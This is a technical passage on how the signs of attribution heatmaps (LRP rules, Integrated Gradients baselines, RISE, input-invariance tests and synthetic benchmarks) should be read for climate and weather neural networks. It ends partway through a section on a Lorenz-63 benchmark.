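*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop to visualise what image networks learn. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU wherever the ReLU is active. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Guided Backprop passes the gradient back only where the ReLU is active and the gradient arriving from the layer above is positive, and sets it to zero elsewhere.

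The final heatmap can still contain negative values, because the weights of the first layer multiply the signal after it has passed the last ReLU. This makes the result easy to misread. The term −3b from the two-cell model can be written with two ReLUs:

−3b = 3 · ReLU(−b) − 3 · ReLU(b)

Cell b has a slope of −3 at every temperature. When b is cold, the first ReLU is active, the signal of +3 passes, and the weight of −1 turns it into −3. When b is warm, the second ReLU is active, and Guided Backprop deletes the signal of −3. The heatmap shows the correct slope when b is cold and zero when it is warm, so a blank cell may still have a strong negative effect on the output.

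Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where the network found a certain pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the target with respect to that map, adds up the results and applies a ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a region that lowered the output looks the same as one with no influence. Without the ReLU, the heatmap would keep its negative values, but it would still be coarse and would cover all the input variables together, so it could not separate the effect of wind from that of humidity.

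Deep Taylor decomposition excludes negative evidence by definition. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) develops it for a non-negative function that measures how much of an object is present in an image. The method looks for a nearby input where the function is zero, called a root point, and attributes the output to the differences from that point. The pixel scores must add up to the output, and none can be negative. The second requirement assumes that no pixel contradicts the presence of the object.

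If a method's scores must be non-negative and sum to the output, an output of zero forces every score to be zero, and the heatmap is blank. This makes sense for a model that detects cats, but a temperature anomaly of zero can result from strong influences that cancel. In the two-cell model f = 2a − 3b with a = 1.5 and b = 1, the contributions are +3 and −3, so the forecast is exactly normal and a blank map would hide both contributions.

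Deep Taylor cannot produce a valid heatmap for a negative output. Mamalakis and colleagues encountered this with a network that classified images by whether circles or squares covered more of the image. In one case, they tried to explain why the network did not choose "squares", whose score before conversion to a probability was negative. Deep Taylor returned nothing, while alpha-1-beta-0 returned negative values for both the squares and the circle, although the squares had raised the score. The two methods give identical results in ReLU networks when the output is positive, so a researcher who looked only at the chosen categories would not have noticed the difference.

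Explaining −f instead of f avoids the restriction on negative outputs. The scores then show which inputs made the forecast cold, but still not which made it less cold.

### Why cold cells need their own rule

Inside a ReLU network, the values passed from one layer to the next are never negative. Several LRP rules rely on this, including the z-plus rule, which Montavon and colleagues derived from Deep Taylor decomposition for non-negative inputs. It divides relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺, the input times the positive part of its weight. When inputs are non-negative, this is the same as alpha-1-beta-0, which keeps the positive part of the whole product. The two rules differ in the first layer of a climate network, where inputs can be negative.

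Montavon and colleagues derived separate rules for other kinds of input. For inputs that can take any value, they chose the root point closest to the actual input. This leads to the w-squared rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ² / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ²) · Rⱼ

The rule never reverses a sign because squares cannot be negative. But it does not include the input's value, so a warm cell and an equally cold one get the same fraction of the neuron's relevance.

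For inputs with a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value hᵢ, such as pixels, they derived the z-B rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ (zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σᵢ (zᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) ] · Rⱼ

The subtracted terms are the smallest contribution the input could make within its limits. The numerator is the actual contribution minus this minimum, so the numerator is never negative.

A neuron with two cold inputs shows how much the choice matters. The neuron computes ReLU(−3p + 2q), with p = q = −1. Cold at p contributes +3 and cold at q contributes −2, so the neuron's value is 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1.

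| First-layer rule | Score for p | Score for q |
|---|---|---|
| z | +3 | −2 |
| alpha-1-beta-0 | +1 | 0 |
| z-plus | 0 | +1 |
| gamma, with γ = 1 | −3 | +4 |
| w-squared | +0.69 | +0.31 |
| z-B, with limits of −2 and +2 | +0.82 | +0.18 |

Every row adds up to 1, so checking the totals would not reveal a problem. Yet z-plus assigns the entire score to q, which lowered the neuron's value, and the gamma rule reverses both signs. A separate first-layer rule prevents these errors. The w-squared and z-B rules correctly give p the larger score, but they also give q a positive score. Because they were designed to keep scores positive, they cannot show that the cold at q lowered the neuron's value.

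For a field of anomalies, the z rule is therefore the better choice in the first layer for showing which cells raised the output and which lowered it. The z-B rule also needs limits on the input values, and anomalies have no natural limits, so a researcher would have to pick them, perhaps from the extremes in the training data. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) points out that the range of the inputs does not determine a unique root point, and concludes that there is no principled way to pick roots and rules.

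### Cyclones and atmospheric rivers

*Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers* (Radke, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose inputs can be positive or negative. The networks label each point on a global map as part of a tropical cyclone, part of an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air) or background. The inputs are water vapour in the air column, sea-level pressure and two components of the wind. The researchers standardised each variable, so values below its mean became negative.

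They used the z rule throughout and read the scores as evidence for or against a label. Under this rule, the sign of the input does not determine the sign of the score. In their maps, for example, the low pressure at the centre of a cyclone is a negative input, but it received positive scores for the label "cyclone". Winds blow in opposite directions on opposite sides of a cyclone, so each wind component has a positive patch next to a negative one. These pairs counted in favour of "cyclone" and against "atmospheric river".

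The scores also depended on which output the researchers explained. In a case from September 2013, they picked a point in the North Atlantic labelled as cyclone and another to its north labelled as atmospheric river. The same patch of very moist air scored strongly positive for the cyclone label at the first point and strongly negative for the river label at the second. To explain a whole cyclone or river, they added up the scores for all its points, and they also plotted positive and negative scores separately to keep them from cancelling.

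The z rule always gives an input of zero a score of zero. This is a weakness with standardised data, where zero means average, because average values can matter. For atmospheric rivers, the water vapour values with noticeable scores fell into two groups, with a gap around the global mean of 19.3 kilograms per square metre. Radke and colleagues could think of no physical reason for the network to ignore average humidity.

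They tested this by adding 10 to all the standardised inputs, which made every value positive, and retraining the network. The retrained network detected cyclones and rivers about as well as before (it scored 37.8 for overlap with experts' labels, compared with 38.1). But the gap disappeared and the most common relevant values were now close to the mean, so the gap had come from the explanation method rather than from what the network had learned.

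The shift can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a network's slope with respect to pressure is −3 and a deep low has a standardised value of −2. Its Input×Gradient score is +6, so the low pressure counts in favour of a cyclone. After the shift, the value is 8 and the score is −24, even if a change in the bias keeps the prediction the same. The shift solves the problem of zeros by moving the baseline far outside the range of real weather, so the scores no longer show the effect of being above or below average.

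### Signed scores from random masks

Methods built for classification can sometimes be adapted. Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) did this with RISE in GeoXplain, a toolkit that explains forecasts from Aurora, Microsoft's AI weather model. RISE hides random parts of the input many times and records the output each time. The original version scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible. This works for the probability of a category, which is never negative and is close to zero when the object is hidden, but a temperature forecast has no comparable baseline near zero.

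GeoXplain does not black out the hidden parts, since a weather map with holes in it would make no physical sense. It blends each field with a smoothed copy of itself, in proportions that vary from place to place. Let Mₖᵢ be the visibility of cell i under mask k, from 0 (fully smoothed) to 1 (the actual value), and let Sₖ be the resulting forecast. The score is

Aᵢ = Σₖ (Sₖ − S̄)(Mₖᵢ − M̄ᵢ) / Σₖ (Mₖᵢ − M̄ᵢ)²

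where S̄ and M̄ᵢ are averages over all the masks. This is the slope of a regression line of the forecast on the cell's visibility. A positive score means that the forecast tends to be higher when the cell shows its actual value, and a negative score means that it tends to be lower.

The two-cell model f = 2a − 3b shows why subtracting the averages matters. Let both cells be one degree warm, let hidden cells be zero, and add a long-term average of 28 °C so that the output is a full temperature. The four possible masks give these forecasts:

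| Visible cells | Forecast (°C) |
|---|---|
| a and b | 27 |
| a only | 30 |
| b only | 25 |
| neither | 28 |

The original RISE score is 28.5 for a (the average of 27 and 30) and 26 for b (the average of 27 and 25). Both scores are large and positive because they mostly reflect the 28 °C baseline. GeoXplain's formula subtracts the hidden average from the visible average. This gives 28.5 − 26.5 = +2 for a and 26 − 29 = −3 for b, which are the correct contributions.

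Four masks cover every case for two cells, but a global map requires randomly sampled masks, which makes the scores noisy. When Koprolin and colleagues computed heatmaps from two independent sets of masks, the correlation between the heatmaps was about 0.06 with 32 masks per set and 0.68 with 1,024. Weak scores could therefore change sign between runs even with 1,024 masks.

GeoXplain also includes a version of ViT-CX, a method that groups similar regions and hides them one group at a time. Its score is the original forecast minus the forecast with the group smoothed, so it has the same sign convention as occlusion. The viewer detects signed scores automatically and centres the colours on zero by default, which avoids the shifted colour scales that some plotting software produces.

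In one example, the researchers explained a July 2024 forecast of humidity over Zurich, at about 1,500 metres above sea level. Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to temperatures southeast of the city and negative scores to those near Lyon, and RISE highlighted similar regions. The negative scores mean the actual temperatures near Lyon lowered the humidity forecast compared with the smoothed field.

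For variables with several altitudes, GeoXplain's masks hide the whole column of air at once, and RISE returns a single map. If warmth near the ground raises the forecast and warmth higher up lowers it by the same amount, the column's score is zero. Integrated Gradients gives each altitude its own map and can show the two effects separately.

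## How does the baseline decide the sign?

The sign of an attribution depends on which side of the baseline the input lies. With a baseline of zeros, a linear model gives input i the score wᵢxᵢ. For any other baseline x′, the quantity to divide up is

f(x) − f(x′) = (c + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) − (c + w₁x′₁ + … + wₙx′ₙ)

The constant c cancels, and each input again appears in only one term, so its score is

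Aᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) point out in *Carefully Choose the Baseline* that wᵢxᵢ is the attribution for a linear model when the baseline is zero, although it can look like the only possible answer.

Suppose a cell is at 10 °C, its normal temperature is 12 °C and the slope is 0.5. The slope is positive whichever baseline is used, but the cell's contribution is 0.5 × (10 − 0) = +5 with a baseline of 0 °C and 0.5 × (10 − 12) = −1 with its normal temperature as the baseline. Both contributions are correct, because the cell makes the output 5 higher than if the cell were at 0 °C and 1 lower than if it were at 12 °C.

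A baseline below the cell's own temperature of 10 °C gives a positive score here, and a baseline above it gives a negative one. For Integrated Gradients, Koprolin and colleagues use a smoothed copy of the weather map as the baseline, so the score compares each cell with its surroundings. If the smoothed value at this cell is 9 °C, the score is +0.5 because the cell is warmer than its neighbours, even though it is colder than normal.

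### What zero stands for

Many attribution tools use a baseline of zeros by default. What that means depends on how the modeller prepared the data.

In raw data, the temperature that zero represents depends on the unit. The cell at 10 °C is at 283.15 K, so its score against a zero baseline is +5 if the network takes temperatures in Celsius and about +142 if it takes them in kelvin. The unit can also change the sign. With the same slope, a cell at −5 °C scores −2.5 in Celsius and about +134 in kelvin.

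In centred data, such as anomalies, zero is the average. The cell at 10 °C becomes −2 and scores 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the same as for raw temperatures with the normal as the baseline. Standardising also divides the input by the standard deviation, σ, which makes the slope σ times steeper, so the score is still (0.5σ) × (−2/σ) = −1.

The average can also be global rather than local. For a network that counts atmospheric rivers, Mamalakis and colleagues standardised each variable with one mean and one standard deviation for all places and days. If a modeller did this with temperature, zero would represent the average over all places and days. A polar cell at −10 °C might be 5 degrees warmer than normal for its location, yet 25 degrees colder than a global average of 15 °C. With a slope of 0.5, the cell scores +2.5 against its local normal and −12.5 against the global average.

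Some researchers use an average state as a neutral baseline. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes a map of standardised zeros as a "neutral atmospheric state" for a weather forecasting network. *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing* (2026) likewise uses the climatological mean of each variable.

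But an average state may never occur in nature. If pressure at two cells alternates between +1 and −1, always with opposite signs, the average is zero at both cells, but neither is ever at zero. Similarly, a long-term average wind map contains no individual storms, but the weather on any real day does. Higgs and colleagues note that average states that never occur are common in data with many dimensions and may cause problems for networks trained on realistic states. Such a network has to extrapolate when it computes the output at the baseline.

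*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that when Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zeros, the first part of the path from that baseline can lie outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the model's slopes. The method still includes those slopes in its average, so they can change a score's size or even its sign.

### One prediction, four baselines

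Mamalakis and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline on a climate task. They used an ensemble of 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from CESM2, a physical climate model. The simulations follow historical conditions until 2014 and then SSP3-7.0, a scenario with high greenhouse gas emissions.

The network was given a map of annual average temperature from one simulation, with 10,512 grid cells, and had to predict that year's global average temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. Natural fluctuations such as El Niño largely cancel in this average, leaving the effect of outside influences such as greenhouse gases, aerosols and volcanoes. To predict this average from a single simulation, the network had to learn which parts of the map to ignore.

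The network had two hidden layers, with eight and five neurons. The researchers trained it on 70 simulations and tested it on the other 10, where its average error was about 0.07 °C. For the year 2022 in one simulation, it predicted 15.4 °C, which was almost exactly right. The researchers explained this prediction with Integrated Gradients and with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in neural networks. Both methods satisfy completeness, so each method's scores had to add up to 15.4 °C minus the network's output at the baseline.

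| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Sum of the scores | Question | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Mostly positive, between 55°S and 55°N and in parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–80 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–80? | Positive over the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, the Southern Ocean and the North Pacific |
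| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Which regions made 2022 cooler than 2025? | Weak, strongest in the North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Which regions made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Negative over most of the globe, strongest in much the same regions as for 1850–80 |

The two methods gave almost identical heatmaps for each baseline, so the differences between the rows come from the baselines. The Himalayas, for example, made a strong positive contribution against 1850–80 and a strong negative one against 2070–2100, but were not a major factor against zero. In the linear formula, a positive slope there would make the score positive against a colder period and negative against a warmer one, which may explain the change of sign.

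Tropical cells may get large scores against the zero baseline simply because they are warm. In a nearly linear network, the score against zero is roughly the slope times the temperature, so a tropical cell at 27 °C can get a large score even if its slope is modest. This explanation is simpler than that of Mamalakis and colleagues, who interpret the heatmap as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. Many tropical regions that stood out against zero did not stand out against the other three baselines. The training and test data also contained no map of 0 °C everywhere.

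The zero baseline is awkward in cold places too. An Antarctic cell at −30 °C with a positive slope contributes negatively, even in a year that is unusually warm there.

The 2025 baseline was more informative about the network. In that simulation, 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so temperatures there were very different from those in 2022. The heatmaps did not highlight the region, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño. Similarly, with the 1850–80 baseline, the high latitudes had warmed a great deal but contributed little to the network's output. The researchers suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to indicate global warming reliably.

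The study explains only one map, and Mamalakis and colleagues describe the task as "semilinear". But they got very similar results from a network with 12 hidden layers, so the effect is not limited to the small network. They also warn against comparing methods that use different baselines. If one researcher used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and another used Deep SHAP with an 1850–80 baseline, their results for the Himalayas would seem to conflict.

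### Why a zero input gets a zero score

A cell that equals its baseline gets a score of zero in the linear formula, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, and also in Integrated Gradients for any network. Input×Gradient and many LRP rules use xᵢ instead of this difference, so they give an input of zero a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. Mamalakis and colleagues call such methods "ignorant to zero input". The gap that Radke and colleagues found around average humidity was an example of this.

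To show why this can mislead, Mamalakis and colleagues use the function

f = cos(x₁) + cos(x₂) + … + cos(xₙ)

When every input is zero, each term is 1 and the output is n. But Input×Gradient gives every input a score of zero, as if none of them contributed to the output.

Whether scores of zero are a mistake depends on the baseline. Against a baseline of zeros, they are correct, because the input and the baseline are the same. Against a baseline of π/2, where the cosine is zero, each input should score 1. Integrated Gradients can compute scores against either baseline, but Input×Gradient and standard LRP can do so only against zeros, unless the user modifies the method or the data.

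In climate data, a value of zero can make a forecast unusual. Suppose a network predicts rainfall from temperature anomalies in the tropical Pacific, with a slope of 0.5 at some cell. If the water stays at its normal temperature in a year when forecasters expected an El Niño anomaly of +2 °C, the cell scores zero against a baseline of normal conditions. Against a baseline of the expected El Niño, it scores 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, so its normal temperature helps explain why the rainfall forecast is lower than it would have been with the El Niño.

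### Shifting every input

Modellers can change the baseline without noticing, just by changing how they record the data. Suppose the output is 0.5x + c, where x is the temperature at the 10 °C cell. If the modeller switches from temperatures to anomalies, x becomes x − 12. Adding 6 to the constant keeps every prediction the same:

0.5(x − 12) + (c + 6) = 0.5x + c

But the Input×Gradient score changes from +5 to −1.

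Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this idea into a test for neural networks. They add a constant mᵢ to each input and change the bias of each first-layer neuron from b to

b* = b − Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ

The neuron's total stays the same, so every later layer receives the same values. The predictions and the slopes do not change. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heatmap should therefore stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

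One test used a network that reads handwritten digits. The pixels originally ran from 0 to 1, and subtracting 1 made them run from −1 to 0. Gradient heatmaps stayed the same, while those from Input×Gradient and LRP changed. Integrated Gradients heatmaps changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was a black image. Black had moved from 0 to −1 along with the other pixels, so the difference between each pixel and the baseline stayed the same.

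Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the test because geoscientists often make such changes, for example from kelvin to Celsius or from raw measurements to anomalies. They used their network that judges whether circles or squares cover more of an image. The shapes originally had a value of 1 and the background 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel changed these values to 0 and −1. The researchers corrected the first-layer biases as Kindermans and colleagues had done, and the predictions stayed the same.

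Five methods gave similar heatmaps before and after the shift:

- The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, depend only on slopes.
- Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution, a method that estimates which part of the input carries the signal, both take their reference from the training data, which had shifted too.
- The fifth method was a version of LRP with a "flat" rule in the lowest layers. This rule divides relevance equally among the connected inputs and ignores their values.

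The heatmaps from Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and the other LRP rules changed a great deal. Most now highlighted the outlines of the shapes and left the interiors blank. The interiors scored zero because their pixels were now zero. Pixels far from any shape had a value of −1, but their slopes were close to zero. Only the background pixels next to a shape had both a non-zero value and a substantial slope, which would explain the outlines.

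A reader could wrongly conclude from these heatmaps that the network uses edges but not areas. The researchers trained a new network on the shifted images and got very similar results, so the bias correction did not cause this pattern.

### A defect or a choice of question?

Kindermans and colleagues regard this dependence on the baseline as a defect, because a heatmap should not change when the network's behaviour has not. They showed how badly it could mislead by choosing the shift

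mᵢ = (desired score) / (slope) − xᵢ

Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired scores. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and +0.3 so that the digit in the image stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the Input×Gradient heatmap for the digit, although the prediction had not changed. It also appeared with Integrated Gradients, whether the baseline was zeros or a black image. They called for research into baselines that are reliable without case-by-case solutions.

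Mamalakis and colleagues instead see the dependence as beneficial because it lets scientists ask different questions. Higgs and colleagues take a similar view. They computed Integrated Gradients scores for their emulator of the Lorenz-63 system, whose possible states form two lobes like a butterfly's wings. With the average state as the baseline, the scores were roughly symmetrical between the lobes. With an extreme state on the left lobe as the baseline, the scores were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. "Neither picture is wrong," they write, because each baseline corresponds to a different question.

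The two views are compatible because they concern different changes. In the shift test, the data moves while the baseline stays put, so the question changes by accident. If the baseline moves too, from x′ to x′ + m, the difference is

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

and Integrated Gradients gives the same heatmap as before, without the cat. In the four-baseline study, the data stayed the same and the researchers changed the question on purpose. Dependence on the baseline is therefore useful when a researcher chooses the baseline and states it, and misleading when a reader does not know what it is. Mamalakis and colleagues observe that geoscience papers typically do not discuss the baseline at all.

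The choice of baseline is more limited in classification. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that the baseline should lie on the decision boundary. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) say in a preprint of their study that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier.

For regression, Letzgus and colleagues ask users to choose a reference value for the output. This choice does not determine the baseline because, as they acknowledge, many inputs can produce the same output. In the two-cell model f = 2a − 3b, the output is zero when both anomalies are zero, and also when a = 3 and b = 2. The table shows how each of these baselines attributes the prediction when both cells are one degree warm.

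| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| a = 3, b = 2 | 0 | −4 | +3 | −1 |

Both signs reverse, even though the reference output and the sum stay the same. A figure therefore needs to include the whole baseline map as well as the output it produces.

Another approach is to average over many baselines, which avoids relying on a single, possibly unrealistic map. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such methods, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients scores over baselines drawn from a reference distribution, typically the training data. But in a linear model, the average score is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average baseline value. Drawing the baselines from 1850–80 or from 2070–2100 would therefore still give the Himalayas opposite signs if 2022 was warmer there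 than the first period's average and cooler than the second's.

Standard quality checks are little help in choosing a baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline if the calculation is accurate. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to graph-based models of the Earth system, reports that just four steps along the path recovered a median of 96% of the difference in output for the points with the largest prediction errors. This confirms that the attributions add up to nearly the right total, but it doesn't show whether the baseline suits the question.

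Faithfulness scores, which measure how well attributions match the network's behaviour, may not distinguish between baselines either. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) estimates Shapley values for networks that predict physical fields. It compares a baseline of zeros with a baseline of each input field's average value on two problems, one of them fluid flow through a porous material. The choice of baseline did not meaningfully change the faithfulness scores, but for one of the flow examples, the two baselines gave attributions with "grave differences".

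Researchers therefore have to choose the baseline based on their scientific question. For forecasts, Higgs and colleagues suggest an average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions). They recommend reporting the baseline with every attribution.

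## How well do signed heatmaps match known answers?

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real climate emulator, so researchers test attribution methods on artificial problems whose answers they can work out in advance. Three of these tests provide evidence about signs. Mamalakis and colleagues published the first, on artificial ocean temperatures, in June 2022 and the second, on images of circles and squares, the same year. In August 2026, Higgs and colleagues derived reference answers for the third from the equations of the Lorenz-63 system.

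In every test, some methods got most of the signs right. But methods that did well on the ocean maps did much worse on the images, and part of the error came from the networks rather than the methods.

### A million artificial ocean maps

For the 2022 ocean test, Mamalakis and colleagues generated one million maps of monthly sea surface temperature anomalies. Each map had 458 ocean cells spaced 10 degrees apart. The anomalies averaged zero and had the same correlations between cells as real observations, so regions that warm and cool together in the real ocean also did so in the generated maps.

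The researchers then invented a climate variable that depends on these maps through an additive function:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ depends only on the anomaly xᵢ in cell i. It is piecewise linear, with six segments of random slope, and equals zero when the anomaly is zero. Cell i therefore contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) relative to a baseline of zeros, whatever the values in the other cells.

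The slopes can differ between warm and cold anomalies. If C(x) is 2x for warm water and −x for cold water, an anomaly of +1 contributes +2 and an anomaly of −1 contributes +1, so both raise the output. The researchers wanted this asymmetry because El Niño and La Niña do not have equal and opposite effects on rainfall outside the tropics.

The researchers trained a network with about 410,000 weights on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000. A million monthly maps cover more than 83,000 years, far longer than any real record, but they used that many so the network could learn F almost perfectly. The network explained just over 99% of the variation in the output, compared with 65% for a linear regression. The researchers then correlated each heatmap with the map of true contributions.

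| Heatmap | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | About 0 |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP with the z rule | About 0.8 |
| Input×Gradient applied to the linear regression | About 0.55 |

Even a perfect gradient would score about zero, so the gradient's score doesn't show whether the gradients were accurate as sensitivities. In a linear model, reversing every anomaly in a map reverses every contribution but leaves the gradient unchanged, so the correlation between gradient and contributions changes sign. Each artificial map was as likely as its opposite, so these correlations average out to zero. The slopes in F vary with temperature, but they are random, so much the same argument applies.

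The invented variable also happened to be highest for maps resembling La Niña and lowest for maps resembling El Niño, so cold water in the eastern tropical Pacific tended to go with a high output. A red patch there could easily mark cold water.

### What does a correlation of 0.8 mean for the signs?

Correlation depends on the size of the scores as well as their sign, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A correlation of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of the signs are right. If the true contributions at three cells are +1, +2 and +3 and a heatmap gives −3, −2 and −1, the correlation is 1 although every sign is wrong.

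A rough conversion is possible if the scores and the true contributions both average zero and follow a joint normal distribution. For a correlation of r, the share of matching signs is then

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which happens to be about 80% for r = 0.8. Most of the mismatches would be at cells with small contributions. The real scores need not follow a normal distribution, so this is only a guide.

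Little of the gap between 0.8 and 1 comes from the methods. On an additive function with a baseline of zeros, occlusion is exact because resetting cell i removes Cᵢ(xᵢ) and nothing else. Integrated Gradients is also exact because adding up the slopes of Cᵢ from 0 to xᵢ gives Cᵢ(xᵢ). If the network had learned F perfectly, both methods would have scored 1, apart from small numerical errors, so their shortfall must come from differences between the network and F.

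Input×Gradient can be wrong even with a perfect network. Suppose a cell's contribution rises by 2 per degree up to an anomaly of +1 and then falls by 1 per degree. At +2, the true contribution is 2 − 1 = +1, but the slope is −1, so Input×Gradient gives 2 × (−1) = −2. In this test, however, its average score was about the same as that of the two exact methods.

The linear regression is further evidence that a heatmap's accuracy depends on the model. Input×Gradient gives exact attributions for a linear model, but its heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the truth because the regression approximated F poorly.

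When a network's inputs vary together, it can predict well and still get their individual contributions wrong. Suppose the temperatures at cells a and b are almost always equal and the true function is 2a − b. A network that learns 0.5a + 0.5b makes nearly the same predictions. With both cells at +1, the true contributions are +2 and −1, but the network's are +0.5 and +0.5. An attribution method that described the network perfectly would therefore give b a positive score, even though b's true contribution is negative.

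The ocean test probably understates this problem. Mamalakis and colleagues gave similar slopes to cells whose temperatures vary together, so moving credit from one cell to its neighbour would often leave the sign unchanged. In the real climate, neighbouring cells may have opposite effects.

The additive function also leaves out interactions, in which one cell's effect depends on another cell's temperature. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all have the same correct answer for a function without interactions, but interactions can make them give different signs even when the function is known exactly, as happened with the two warm cells whose effects interfered. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that an additive function may not represent more complex physical problems.

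### Positive and negative outputs

Two maps from the test set, one with a positive output and one with a negative output, show whether the heatmap signs are still correct when the prediction is below zero. Unless otherwise noted, the table gives each heatmap's correlation with the true contributions.

| | Positive output | Negative output |
|---|---|---|
| True output | +0.0660 | −0.1474 |
| Network's prediction | +0.0802 | −0.1383 |
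| Gradient | −0.08 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP with the z rule | About 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 |
| LRP with alpha-1-beta-0 | No negative scores; 0.58 with the size of the contributions | No positive scores |
| Deep Taylor | No negative scores; 0.58 with the size of the contributions | No heatmap |

Input×Gradient and the three methods grouped with it did equally well in both cases, so their scores follow the contribution reading even when the output is negative. If they had followed the support reading, the correlation for the negative output would have been around −0.8.

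The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives every input the same sign as the output, so it could not show both positive and negative contributions. It also highlighted cells that worked against the prediction. For the positive output, it gave positive scores to the whole Atlantic, which had lowered the output. Across the test set, its scores matched the size of all the contributions, regardless of sign, better than they matched the positive contributions alone. When the researchers applied the rule to a linear model, it highlighted only cells with positive contributions. They suspect that the rule is more likely to highlight cells with negative contributions as models become more complex.

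### Circles and squares

The second test from 2022 used the convolutional network that classifies images by whether circles or squares cover more of the image. To train it, Mamalakis and colleagues generated 450,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames. The network then classified just over 99% of 50,000 new images correctly.

The network has one output for "circles" and one for "squares". Against a blank image, each pixel in a square frame should count as +1 towards "squares" and each pixel in a circular frame as −1. In one image, the squares covered 270 pixels and the circle 180, for a total of +90. In another, the circle covered 342 pixels and the squares 255.

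The best methods from the ocean test did less well here. The table gives approximate correlations with the true contributions in the example images.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Composite LRP (z rule near the output, alpha-1-beta-0 in the convolutional layers) | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Composite LRP with a flat rule in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
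| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 and Deep Taylor | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Across many images, composite LRP again did best and alpha-1-beta-0 worst. Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients mostly gave the shapes the right signs, but their heatmaps were noisy. The researchers attribute some of the noise to "gradient shattering", in which slopes vary more erratically between neighbouring inputs as a network gets deeper.

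Plain gradients also had mostly the right signs in this test, unlike in the ocean test, because the pixels were never negative.

Mamalakis and colleagues also applied the attribution methods to the low score for "squares" in the image where the circle covered more area. The squares raised this score and the circle lowered it, the reverse of their true contributions to the score for "circles". Composite LRP reproduced the reversal, so it had not simply marked the larger shape as positive. The gradient-based methods and Deep SHAP also distinguished the two signs, but with more noise. This case is the image test's closest equivalent to a negative anomaly forecast, because the score for "squares" was negative.

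But the answer key is less certain than in the ocean test. A pixel counts only if its neighbours complete a frame, so its contribution also depends on their values. Giving every pixel in a frame equal credit is reasonable, but a network could recognise squares mainly by their corners. Composite LRP was also among the methods whose heatmaps changed in the shift test.

The same paper applied the methods to climate simulations, using the network that counts atmospheric rivers. That network was nearly twice as deep and classified only 62% of the test maps correctly, and there were no known answers to check its heatmaps against. The heatmaps from Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the z rule were too noisy to interpret. For a map with two rivers, the clearer methods highlighted roughly the same patterns for "two or more rivers" and "no rivers", with opposite signs. Correct heatmaps would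 show this, but it is weak evidence that the signs were right, because even alpha-1-beta-0 produces opposite colours whenever one score is positive and the other negative.

### References from the Lorenz-63 equations

The test by Higgs and colleagues includes the interactions that the ocean test left out. The Lorenz-63 system is a much simplified model of air or water moving as it is heated from below:

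dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy are interactions, so the effect of x on y, for example, depends on z. The researchers trained a small network, with about 13,000 weights, to predict all three variables 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variation in new data.

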